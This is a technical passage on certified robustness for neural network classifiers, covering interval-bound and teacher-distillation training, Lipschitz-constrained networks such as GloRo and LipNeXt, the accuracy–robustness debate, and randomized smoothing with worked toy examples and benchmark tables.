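Adversarial training constrains the network too little for certification and IBP training constrains it too much, so most recent methods combine them. They run an attack to find x_adv, an input in the ball with a high loss, and use interval bounds only as much as is necessary for certification.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a smaller box. It picks a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and places a box of radius λε as close to x_adv as possible without leaving the original ball. Its loss is

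L_SABR = IBP loss over the box of radius λε around x_c,

where x_c is the adjusted centre. If λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In the toy network with λ = 0.5, a strong attack finds (0.8, 0.5), and SABR moves the centre to (0.9, 0.5). The IBP bound on the margin over the small box is 0.4, so the loss is 0.513, compared with 0.598 for the full ball.

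*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced simpler mixtures. Let L_adv be the loss at x_adv and L_IBP the IBP loss over the full ball. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

Here α is a mixing weight from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the score differences before computing the loss:

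L_CC = L((1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_IBP),

where z_adv holds the score differences at x_adv and z_IBP their IBP lower bounds. With the weak attack on the toy network and α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives 0.485 and CC-IBP 0.474.

Two methods from 2026 add a *teacher*, a second network that has already gone through adversarial training. The network in training, called the student, learns partly by imitating it. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, proposed CC-Dist, which compares the two networks' features, the values of the last hidden layer. Its loss is

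L_CC-Dist = L_CC + γ · Σⱼ max((lⱼ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ − tⱼ)²).

Here tⱼ is the teacher's feature j at the unaltered input. lⱼ mixes the student's feature j at x_adv with its IBP lower bound, and uⱼ mixes it with the upper bound, both using the same α as in L_CC. The penalty is small when the whole interval from lⱼ to uⱼ lies close to tⱼ. De Palma usually set γ to 5 divided by the number of features.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares the probabilities that the two networks assign to the classes:

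L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are the same. The student receives the attacked input, and its target is the teacher's answer to the clean one. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but under AD-CERT, if the teacher assigns 70% to cat and 20% to dog, the first term is smallest when the student's score for cat exceeds its score for dog by ln 3.5, or about 1.25. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target gives a smoother loss, which may be why the method works.

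### Why the mixed losses are not sound bounds

A training loss is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss if it is never lower than the loss at any input in the ball. The IBP and CROWN-IBP losses are sound bounds, but those of SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT are not.

SABR covers only part of the ball, and the worst input may lie outside that part. In the toy network, suppose the attack stops at (0.9, 0.5) and λ = 0.1. The SABR loss is then 0.397, but the exact worst-case loss is 0.437. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss, which is at most the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which is at least the worst-case loss, so the average can be above or below it. With the same weak attack and α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.373, which is also below the worst case. The MTL-IBP loss would be a valid upper bound if the attack always found the worst input, but confirming this during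 training would take too much computation.

CC-Dist inherits the problem from CC-IBP, and its extra penalty measures a distance between features, which does not bound the classification loss. AD-CERT's first term is neither an upper nor a lower bound on cross-entropy. Suppose the attack finds the toy network's worst input, where the student assigns class A a probability of 64.6%. If the teacher's probability at the clean input is also 64.6%, the KL term is 0. At α = 0.01 the whole loss is then 0.006, far below the cross-entropy of 0.437 at the worst input. The gradient of this loss can still improve the weights, but its value is a poor measure of the worst case.

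These methods often give the interval bounds very little weight. Melis and colleagues used α = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At 8/255 they needed α = 0.5. When they lowered α step by step on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

The attack also makes training slower. SABR and MTL-IBP with an eight-step attack take about five times as long per batch as IBP, and AD-CERT needs one more forward pass through the teacher.

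### Results in 2026

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the best published results for earlier methods. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. SortNet has a special architecture with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its outputs can change.

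| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
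| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Combining adversarial attacks with interval bounds has clearly helped at the smaller radii. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine percentage points higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and eight points higher on TinyImageNet, and its clean accuracy is 12 to 13 points higher. At 8/255, the best of these methods improves certified accuracy over IBP by only about half a point, although clean accuracy has improved by several points. SortNet does much better at this radius, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations here.

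The order of the most recent methods is much less certain. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by less than half a point of certified accuracy in every column, and the CC-Dist figures come from one training run. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own software with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with De Palma's six-run average of 64.43%. Differences in teacher, settings and software can therefore matter more than the choice between these two methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also found, after re-tuning several methods, that recent advances were smaller than the original papers suggested.

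### Robust under attack but almost impossible to certify

A teacher can withstand strong attacks and still be hard to verify. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher of Melis and colleagues correctly classified 88.67% of clean test images and 72.41% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. But when they ran a complete verifier on the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it verified none of them.

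The AD-CERT student has the same architecture as the teacher. Its clean accuracy (79.21%) and its accuracy under attack (68.39%) are both lower than the teacher's, but its certified accuracy is 65.08%. The share of test images on which the student is both correct and truly robust must therefore lie between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the teacher, the attacks show that this share is at most 72.41%, but the verifier's lower bound is close to zero. Nobody can therefore prove that the teacher is more robust than the student, although it may well be.

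Ten images are a small sample. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all test images, it would still fail on ten random ones about 6% of the time. De Palma's larger check gives firmer evidence. He ran a verifier on the first 500 test images for each of several teachers and their CC-Dist students, with up to 600 seconds per image:

| Benchmark | Teacher, certified | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|
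| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.4% | 32.6% |

The TinyImageNet teacher could be partly certified, so adversarial training does not always rule out certification, but the students did far better in every case. Mangal and colleagues argued in 2023 that certification is useful mainly for networks trained for it, because a fast, loose certifier fails on most other networks and a complete one takes too long. The teachers' results fit this argument, even with the much better verifiers of 2026.

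### What training itself guarantees

Even with a sound loss such as IBP's, training guarantees very little, because each step computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss only for the examples in the current batch, at the current ε and with the current weights. If the bound for an example is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the sum of exp(−zᵢ) is below 1, so every zᵢ is positive throughout the ball and the example is certified. The toy network's IBP loss is below this threshold at ε = 0.2, where it is 0.598, and reaches ln 2 exactly at ε = 0.25, where IBP stops certifying the input.

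A certificate computed during a training step applies only to the weights used in that step. The step then changes the weights, and the next batch contains other examples, so the bound may no longer hold for the earlier ones. A low average loss is even weaker evidence, because a few examples can still have large losses. In some cases, training never computes a bound for the final weights. Melis and colleagues, for example, average the weights from many steps at the end of training, and no step has used exactly that average.

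A training bound does not cover new inputs. A network can have a positive margin everywhere in the ball around each training image and still misclassify a new image, or classify it correctly but fail after a tiny change to it. SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT do not provide a guarantee even for the current training batch.

Each certificate therefore requires running a certifier on the finished network, with its weights fixed, at the input in question. The proof uses only the weights and the input, as in the proof that the toy network is robust at (1, 0.5). A sound certifier therefore remains sound whether the weights came from training on an unsound loss, training on an ordinary loss or a random number generator. If training underestimated the worst-case loss, the certifier will fail more often and certified accuracy will be lower, but the certificates it issues will be no weaker.

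An unsound loss can fall during training while the network becomes harder to certify, so it is a poor basis for choosing which version of the weights to keep. Melis and colleagues give this as their reason for averaging weights instead of selecting the version with the lowest robust loss.

Certification can take longer than training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours for training and about 73 hours for certification on the same kind of hardware, even though they ran AutoAttack and the faster certifiers before branch and bound. Much of that time can go to images that remain undecided. Of the 10,000 test images, 331 survived every attack but could not be certified, and each could take up to 1,000 seconds.

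## Training networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A certifier must recompute interval and linear bounds for every input. It can avoid this if the network's *Lipschitz constant* is known, because that number limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, for all inputs. If the constant is small, only a large change in the input can eliminate a large margin.

### Dividing the margin by the constant

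Suppose the margin m has Lipschitz constant K in the ℓ2 norm. Moving from x to x′ then lowers the margin by at most K times the distance:

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖ is below m(x)/K, so the prediction cannot change within that distance. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore at least

m(x) / K.

With several rival classes, each has its own margin and Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius is the smallest ratio of margin to constant. Some networks instead have a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole list of scores. Because a perturbation can lower the top score while raising a rival's, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the smallest margin divided by √2 · L.

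The simplest way to find K is to multiply the constants of the layers. A matrix's constant is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The toy network's first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The output weights (1, 1) also have norm √2, so K = 2. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 0.5, which equals the true radius.

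The same constant gives too small a radius at some other inputs. At (0, 2) the margin is again 1, so the certificate is again 0.5. But h2 is 0 throughout the neighbourhood of this input, so m = x1 + x2 − 1, which changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. The true radius is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71. A *local* Lipschitz constant, which covers only the ball around one input, would give the exact radius here, but a certifier would have to compute it separately for each input.

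### Why the product is usually loose

The toy network's first layer stretches all directions equally. Most layers stretch some directions more than others, and the product of their norms is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has norm 10 and the product is 100. But together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. These errors multiply with depth, so a product that overestimates by a factor of 1.5 per layer is more than 3,300 times too large after 20 layers.

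A better estimate of K would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because its outputs can change sharply with small changes in the input. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image and found that it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Training therefore has to produce a small Lipschitz constant, a tight bound on it, and margins that are large relative to it.

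### GloRo networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the certificate into the network itself. Their GloRo networks have an extra output, written ⊥, for inputs that the network cannot certify. Its score is

f⊥(x) = max over rival classes i of (fᵢ(x) + εKᵢ),

where Kᵢ bounds how fast the gap between the predicted class and class i can change. If the predicted class still has the highest score, no rival can overtake it within ε.

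In the toy network at (1, 0.5), class A scores 2 and class B scores 1. For ε = 0.4, the score of ⊥ is 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, so the network certifies its answer. For ε = 0.6, the score of ⊥ is 2.2, so the network outputs ⊥, which a deployed system can treat as an abstention.

During training, ⊥ is an ordinary class that is never the correct label. At ε = 0.4, the toy network's cross-entropy loss is 0.78 with the extra class and 0.31 without it. Gradient descent can reduce the difference by widening the margin or lowering K, so the loss penalises steepness only where it prevents certification. On handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues certified 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, more than any earlier method.

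They also proved that if local constants certify a classifier on a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that gives the same answers on that set and can be certified on all of it using its global constant. They add that training may not find this classifier.

The original GloRo loss works less well with many classes, because ⊥ depends only on the most threatening rival class. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that early in training this rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of TinyImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Progress against one rival could then be lost when training shifted to another. Their replacement, the EMMA loss, raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once.

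### Orthogonal layers and linear residual blocks

Another approach is to restrict the weights so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The product of their norms is therefore exactly the Lipschitz constant of their composition. ReLUs would make this product inexact by replacing negative numbers with zero, so many of these networks use MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs without changing their values.

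An ordinary training step does not keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal. Another is to compute W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula whose result is always exactly orthogonal. The Cayley transform, for example, sets A = θ − θᵀ and W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. However, every training step must then evaluate the formula and differentiate through it.

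Deep networks pose a further problem because most of them use residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output: r(x) = x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K_g, a quick bound for the block is 1 + K_g. This bound is tight only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction when g stretches x most. If g rotates its input by 90 degrees, the bound is 2, but x and g(x) are perpendicular, so the true constant is √2. After ten such blocks, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is 32.

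Hu and colleagues solved this with LiResNet, in which g is a single convolution and the nonlinear functions come after each addition. The block is then one linear operation, and a standard algorithm can estimate its norm directly. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, extra depth improved LiResNet but not earlier Lipschitz architectures. LiResNet also gave the first deterministic certificates at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 35.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

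### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended this line of work to networks with one to two billion parameters. They call their training method "constraint-free" because it needs neither a penalty nor a formula that turns free parameters into orthogonal weights. Each step multiplies an orthogonal weight matrix by another orthogonal matrix:

W ← W · exp(A).

The optimiser computes A, a small matrix satisfying Aᵀ = −A, from the gradient. The exponential of any such matrix is a rotation, so W remains orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by t radians.

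Exact matrix exponentials are slow to compute, so LipNeXt uses the first few terms of a series, such as I + A + A²/2 when A is very small. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in ten million. The optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch to stop such errors from building up.

The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, which is usually done with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on each channel separately preserves all lengths only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

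The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, include AOL, an earlier Lipschitz network:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

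These are ℓ2 radii, so the figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results for IBP and its successors. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size alters each color value by less than one brightness step.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
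| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Larger networks had modestly higher certified accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% at radius 36/255 after training with generated images, half a percentage point less than LipNeXt achieved without them. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide, which gave it about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference.

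### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

SortNet applies the same idea to the ℓ∞ norm. Each unit adds a learned constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them and returns a weighted sum of the sorted list, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If each input changes by at most ε, each absolute value and each entry of the sorted list also changes by at most ε, and so does the weighted sum. This bound holds through any number of layers. In a network built only from these units, the top score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the margin between the top two scores.

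This design helps explain why SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, more than four points above the IBP-based methods. IBP training gives up accuracy to keep the intervals narrow, whereas SortNet's units cannot widen an interval. At 2/255, SortNet did worse than the newer IBP-based methods, probably because at small radii those methods can leave their interval bounds loose and rely on branch and bound for the final proof.

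### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

The two LipNeXt models for ImageNet have the same architecture and size, but the one trained for radius 1 has 16 points lower clean accuracy than the other. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are inherent in classification or a fault of current methods.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a trade-off between the two can be inherent, and constructed a dataset to prove it. In a version with illustrative numbers, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can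 shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, so that their average almost always has the wrong sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high accuracy under attack on this data. After the attack, an example labelled +1 with a correct strong feature looks like an ordinary example labelled −1 with an incorrect one. Ordinary examples with an incorrect strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of the data, so it can get at most a fifth of these examples wrong. It must therefore misclassify at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look like them, which limits its accuracy under attack to at most 19%.

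Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image datasets are different. They measured the distances between images with different labels and found that they were more than twice the usual ε. The perturbation balls around such images therefore do not overlap, so a classifier can be both correct and constant on every ball. Mangal and colleagues side with them, objecting that two almost identical inputs in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues can have different correct labels, so asking for robustness there makes no sense.

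The reply is right about separated classes, but measuring distances in a dataset is weak evidence that the classes are separated. A sample from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same test, because with 10,000 noisy features, two random examples typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, far more than twice 0.06. A better reason to expect separation in photographs is that a change too small to see should not alter what a photograph shows.

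### Leino's existence result and its cost

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that for the ℓ2 norm, any accurate and robust classifier can be represented by a network function that is quick to certify. The new function gives the predicted class a score of d(x), the distance from x to the original classifier's decision boundary, and gives every other class a score of 0. The predictions stay the same, and the margin is now d(x).

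This margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If x and x′ belong to the same class, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary, d(x) and d(x′), differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If they belong to different classes, the line between them crosses the boundary, so d(x) + d(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖. The margin divided by its Lipschitz constant is therefore the exact radius at every input. This does not contradict the NP-completeness of verification, which applies when the network is given, because the theorem assumes that the designer can choose the scores.

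However, a piecewise linear network, such as one with ReLU or MinMax units, cannot compute d(x) exactly near a corner of the boundary, because points at a fixed distance from the corner form an arc, which the network can only approximate with straight pieces. Leino illustrates this with the function max(x1, x2), whose sign separates two classes along a right-angled boundary. At (0.4, 0.4) the margin is 0.4 and K is 1, so the certified radius is 0.4, but the true distance to the boundary is about 0.57.

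The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. Beyond such a corner, the simple network cannot certify at ε any point whose coordinates all lie between 0 and ε. In two dimensions, 21% of these points are in fact robust, and in ten dimensions over 99% are.

More units can round off the corner. In Leino's experiment with the two-dimensional boundary, two hidden units were enough to separate the classes robustly. A network with 20 units could not certify all the data, and only one with 200 units came close to certifying 100%. Leino warns against extrapolating from this toy example, but it shows that a network may need much more capacity to be certified as robust than to be robust. He suggests smooth activation functions as an alternative to adding units.

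### What existence leaves open about learning

Leino's construction starts from a known decision boundary, whereas training has only a finite set of labelled examples. Gradient descent may also fail to find the right function, even if the network is large enough to represent it. Leino adds that training rewards a network for rounding corners near training images, so the network may fail to certify a new image near another corner even when its prediction there is correct and robust.

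Leino notes that 100% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is possible in principle, because the classes are separated at much larger radii than researchers usually certify. The best LipNeXt model reaches only 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. Some of the shortfall comes from a lack of data, since adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter model by six points and also improved its clean accuracy.

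Developers still have to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains how the limit on the Lipschitz constant during training controls this trade-off. A low limit forces the scores to change slowly as the input changes, which favours robustness but makes it harder to fit sharp transitions between classes. Rescaling the scores after training does not change the certified radius, because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

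### Fast certificates, but not for standard attention

The Lipschitz constant K depends only on the weights, so a developer can compute it once after training. Certifying a new input then takes one forward pass, which the prediction needs anyway, plus a subtraction and a division. This gives a certificate for every radius up to the margin divided by K. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) labelled and certified street scenes of about a million pixels in roughly 0.1 seconds each, compared with about a minute for a method based on random sampling.

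The method does not work with standard attention layers, the main component of transformers. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of the items themselves. Suppose the sequence consists of two numbers, a and b, and the new value of the first is their average with weights proportional to exp(a·a) and exp(a·b). At a = 0, the derivative of this value with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. It is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, and it grows without limit as b increases, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Limiting the range of the inputs makes the constant finite, but it can still be too large to certify anything useful.

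Several researchers have designed attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, for example by basing the attention weights on distances instead of dot products. When Hu, Zou and colleagues tried such layers, none came close to LiResNet in certified accuracy. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

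## Certifying by majority vote over noisy inputs

Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants are calculated from the arithmetic inside a network, which limits the network's size and the operations it can contain. *Randomized smoothing* uses only the network's outputs. It adds different random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. A change to the input that is small compared with the noise can shift the vote only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The method works with any classifier, including standard transformers, but each certificate has a small probability of being wrong and requires thousands of runs of the network.

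### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the *base classifier*, usually a neural network. The *smoothed classifier* g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c),

where δ adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every input number.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for g that improved on two earlier ones. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class a probability of at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x in the ℓ2 norm than

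R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The other classes together cannot have more than 1 − p_A, and using this value for p_B gives a simpler formula:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The noise is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise added to it typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28.

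### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof bounds how many votes class A could lose under a perturbation of length r. The classifier f assigns at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x to A, and the perturbation shifts all these copies together by a distance r. Many classifiers are consistent with the original vote, so the proof uses the one for which A's share falls most.

Moving the cloud makes points further along the direction of the perturbation more likely and points behind less likely. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to the points furthest back, until they make up a share p_A of the original cloud, and assigns everything else to a rival. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the move, A's share is

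Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

which is above one half exactly when r is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

No formula that uses only σ and these two probabilities can certify a larger radius, because the half-space classifier has the same probabilities and changes its answer just beyond R. A linear base classifier with two classes is itself a half-space classifier, so R equals the true radius. For other networks, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose σ = 1 and f predicts class B for numbers between −0.66 and 0.66 and class A for all others. A gets 51% of the vote at 0 and more everywhere else, so g always returns A. The true radius at 0 is therefore infinite, but the certified radius is only about 0.02.

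### The certificate does not cover the network itself

The toy network f and its smoothed version g can give different answers for the same input. With σ = 0.5, f assigns about 89% of noisy copies of the input (1, 0.5) to class A, so g has a certified radius of 0.62 there. The true radius of f at that input is 0.5. At (0.45, 0.5), which is 0.55 away, f predicts B while g still predicts A. A developer who certifies g but deploys f on the unaltered input therefore has no guarantee.

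Changing how the vote works can also invalidate the formula. Some systems, for example, discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. Copies below −1 vote for class 0, copies above 1 vote for class 1, and the system discards the rest. For an input at −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The share of remaining votes is misleading because the number of discarded copies also changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues correct this by including discarded copies in the total. Class 0 then has 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula with both p_A and p_B gives exactly 0.1. In a published system with such a filter, they found inputs whose prediction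 changed inside the uncorrected radius.

### Predicting a class

For a neural network, nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure PREDICT returns a class without a radius:

1. Classify n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split their votes so unevenly.
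4. If the probability of such a split is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes. The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

More samples make it easier to tell the leading class from the runner-up, so PREDICT abstains less often. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

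| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000 raised the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds. Abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, but wrong answers rose by seven points and correct answers by only four.

### Certifying a radius

The second procedure, CERTIFY, returns both a class and a radius:

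1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and select the most common class.
2. Classify n new copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for the selected class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p_A, which is below the true vote share with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class may come first in one batch partly by chance, which would make its count in that batch too high.

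With α = 0.001, a class needs about 90,300 of 100,000 votes for a lower bound of 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that the true share is 100%. Its lower bound is α^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p_A | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

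A thousandfold increase in samples raises the maximum radius by a factor of about 2.5. Certifying a larger radius usually requires a larger σ.

A certificate guarantees that g does not change its class within the radius, but an attacker may still be able to make PREDICT abstain there. For the half-space classifier with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. An attacker who moves the input by 0.6 reduces the winning class's share to about 53%, and PREDICT with 100 copies then abstains more than 99% of the time.

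### What α covers

The probability α refers only to the random noise. For any given input, including one chosen by an attacker, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. The share of certificates that are false can still be higher than 0.1%. If CERTIFY succeeded on only 100 of the inputs, ten false certificates would be a tenth of them.

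If CERTIFY draws new noise each time, an attacker who submits the same non-robust input 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of receiving at least one false certificate. CERTIFY's calculation also assumes exact Gaussian noise, which computers can only approximate. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) therefore proved a version for discrete noise in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*.

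Hu et al.'s LipNeXt paper argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses if it produces any false certificates, and that lowering the error probability α takes many more noisy copies. But for a unanimous vote, lowering α from 0.001 to one in ten million takes only 2.3 times as many copies for the same radius. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the same change in α would reduce the maximum radius from 1.91 to 1.80. The error probability can therefore be tiny, although it is never zero.

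### Choosing the noise level

For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise also hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes and wins by smaller majorities. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each σ. The table gives their certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii, with clean accuracy in the column for radius 0:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
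|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

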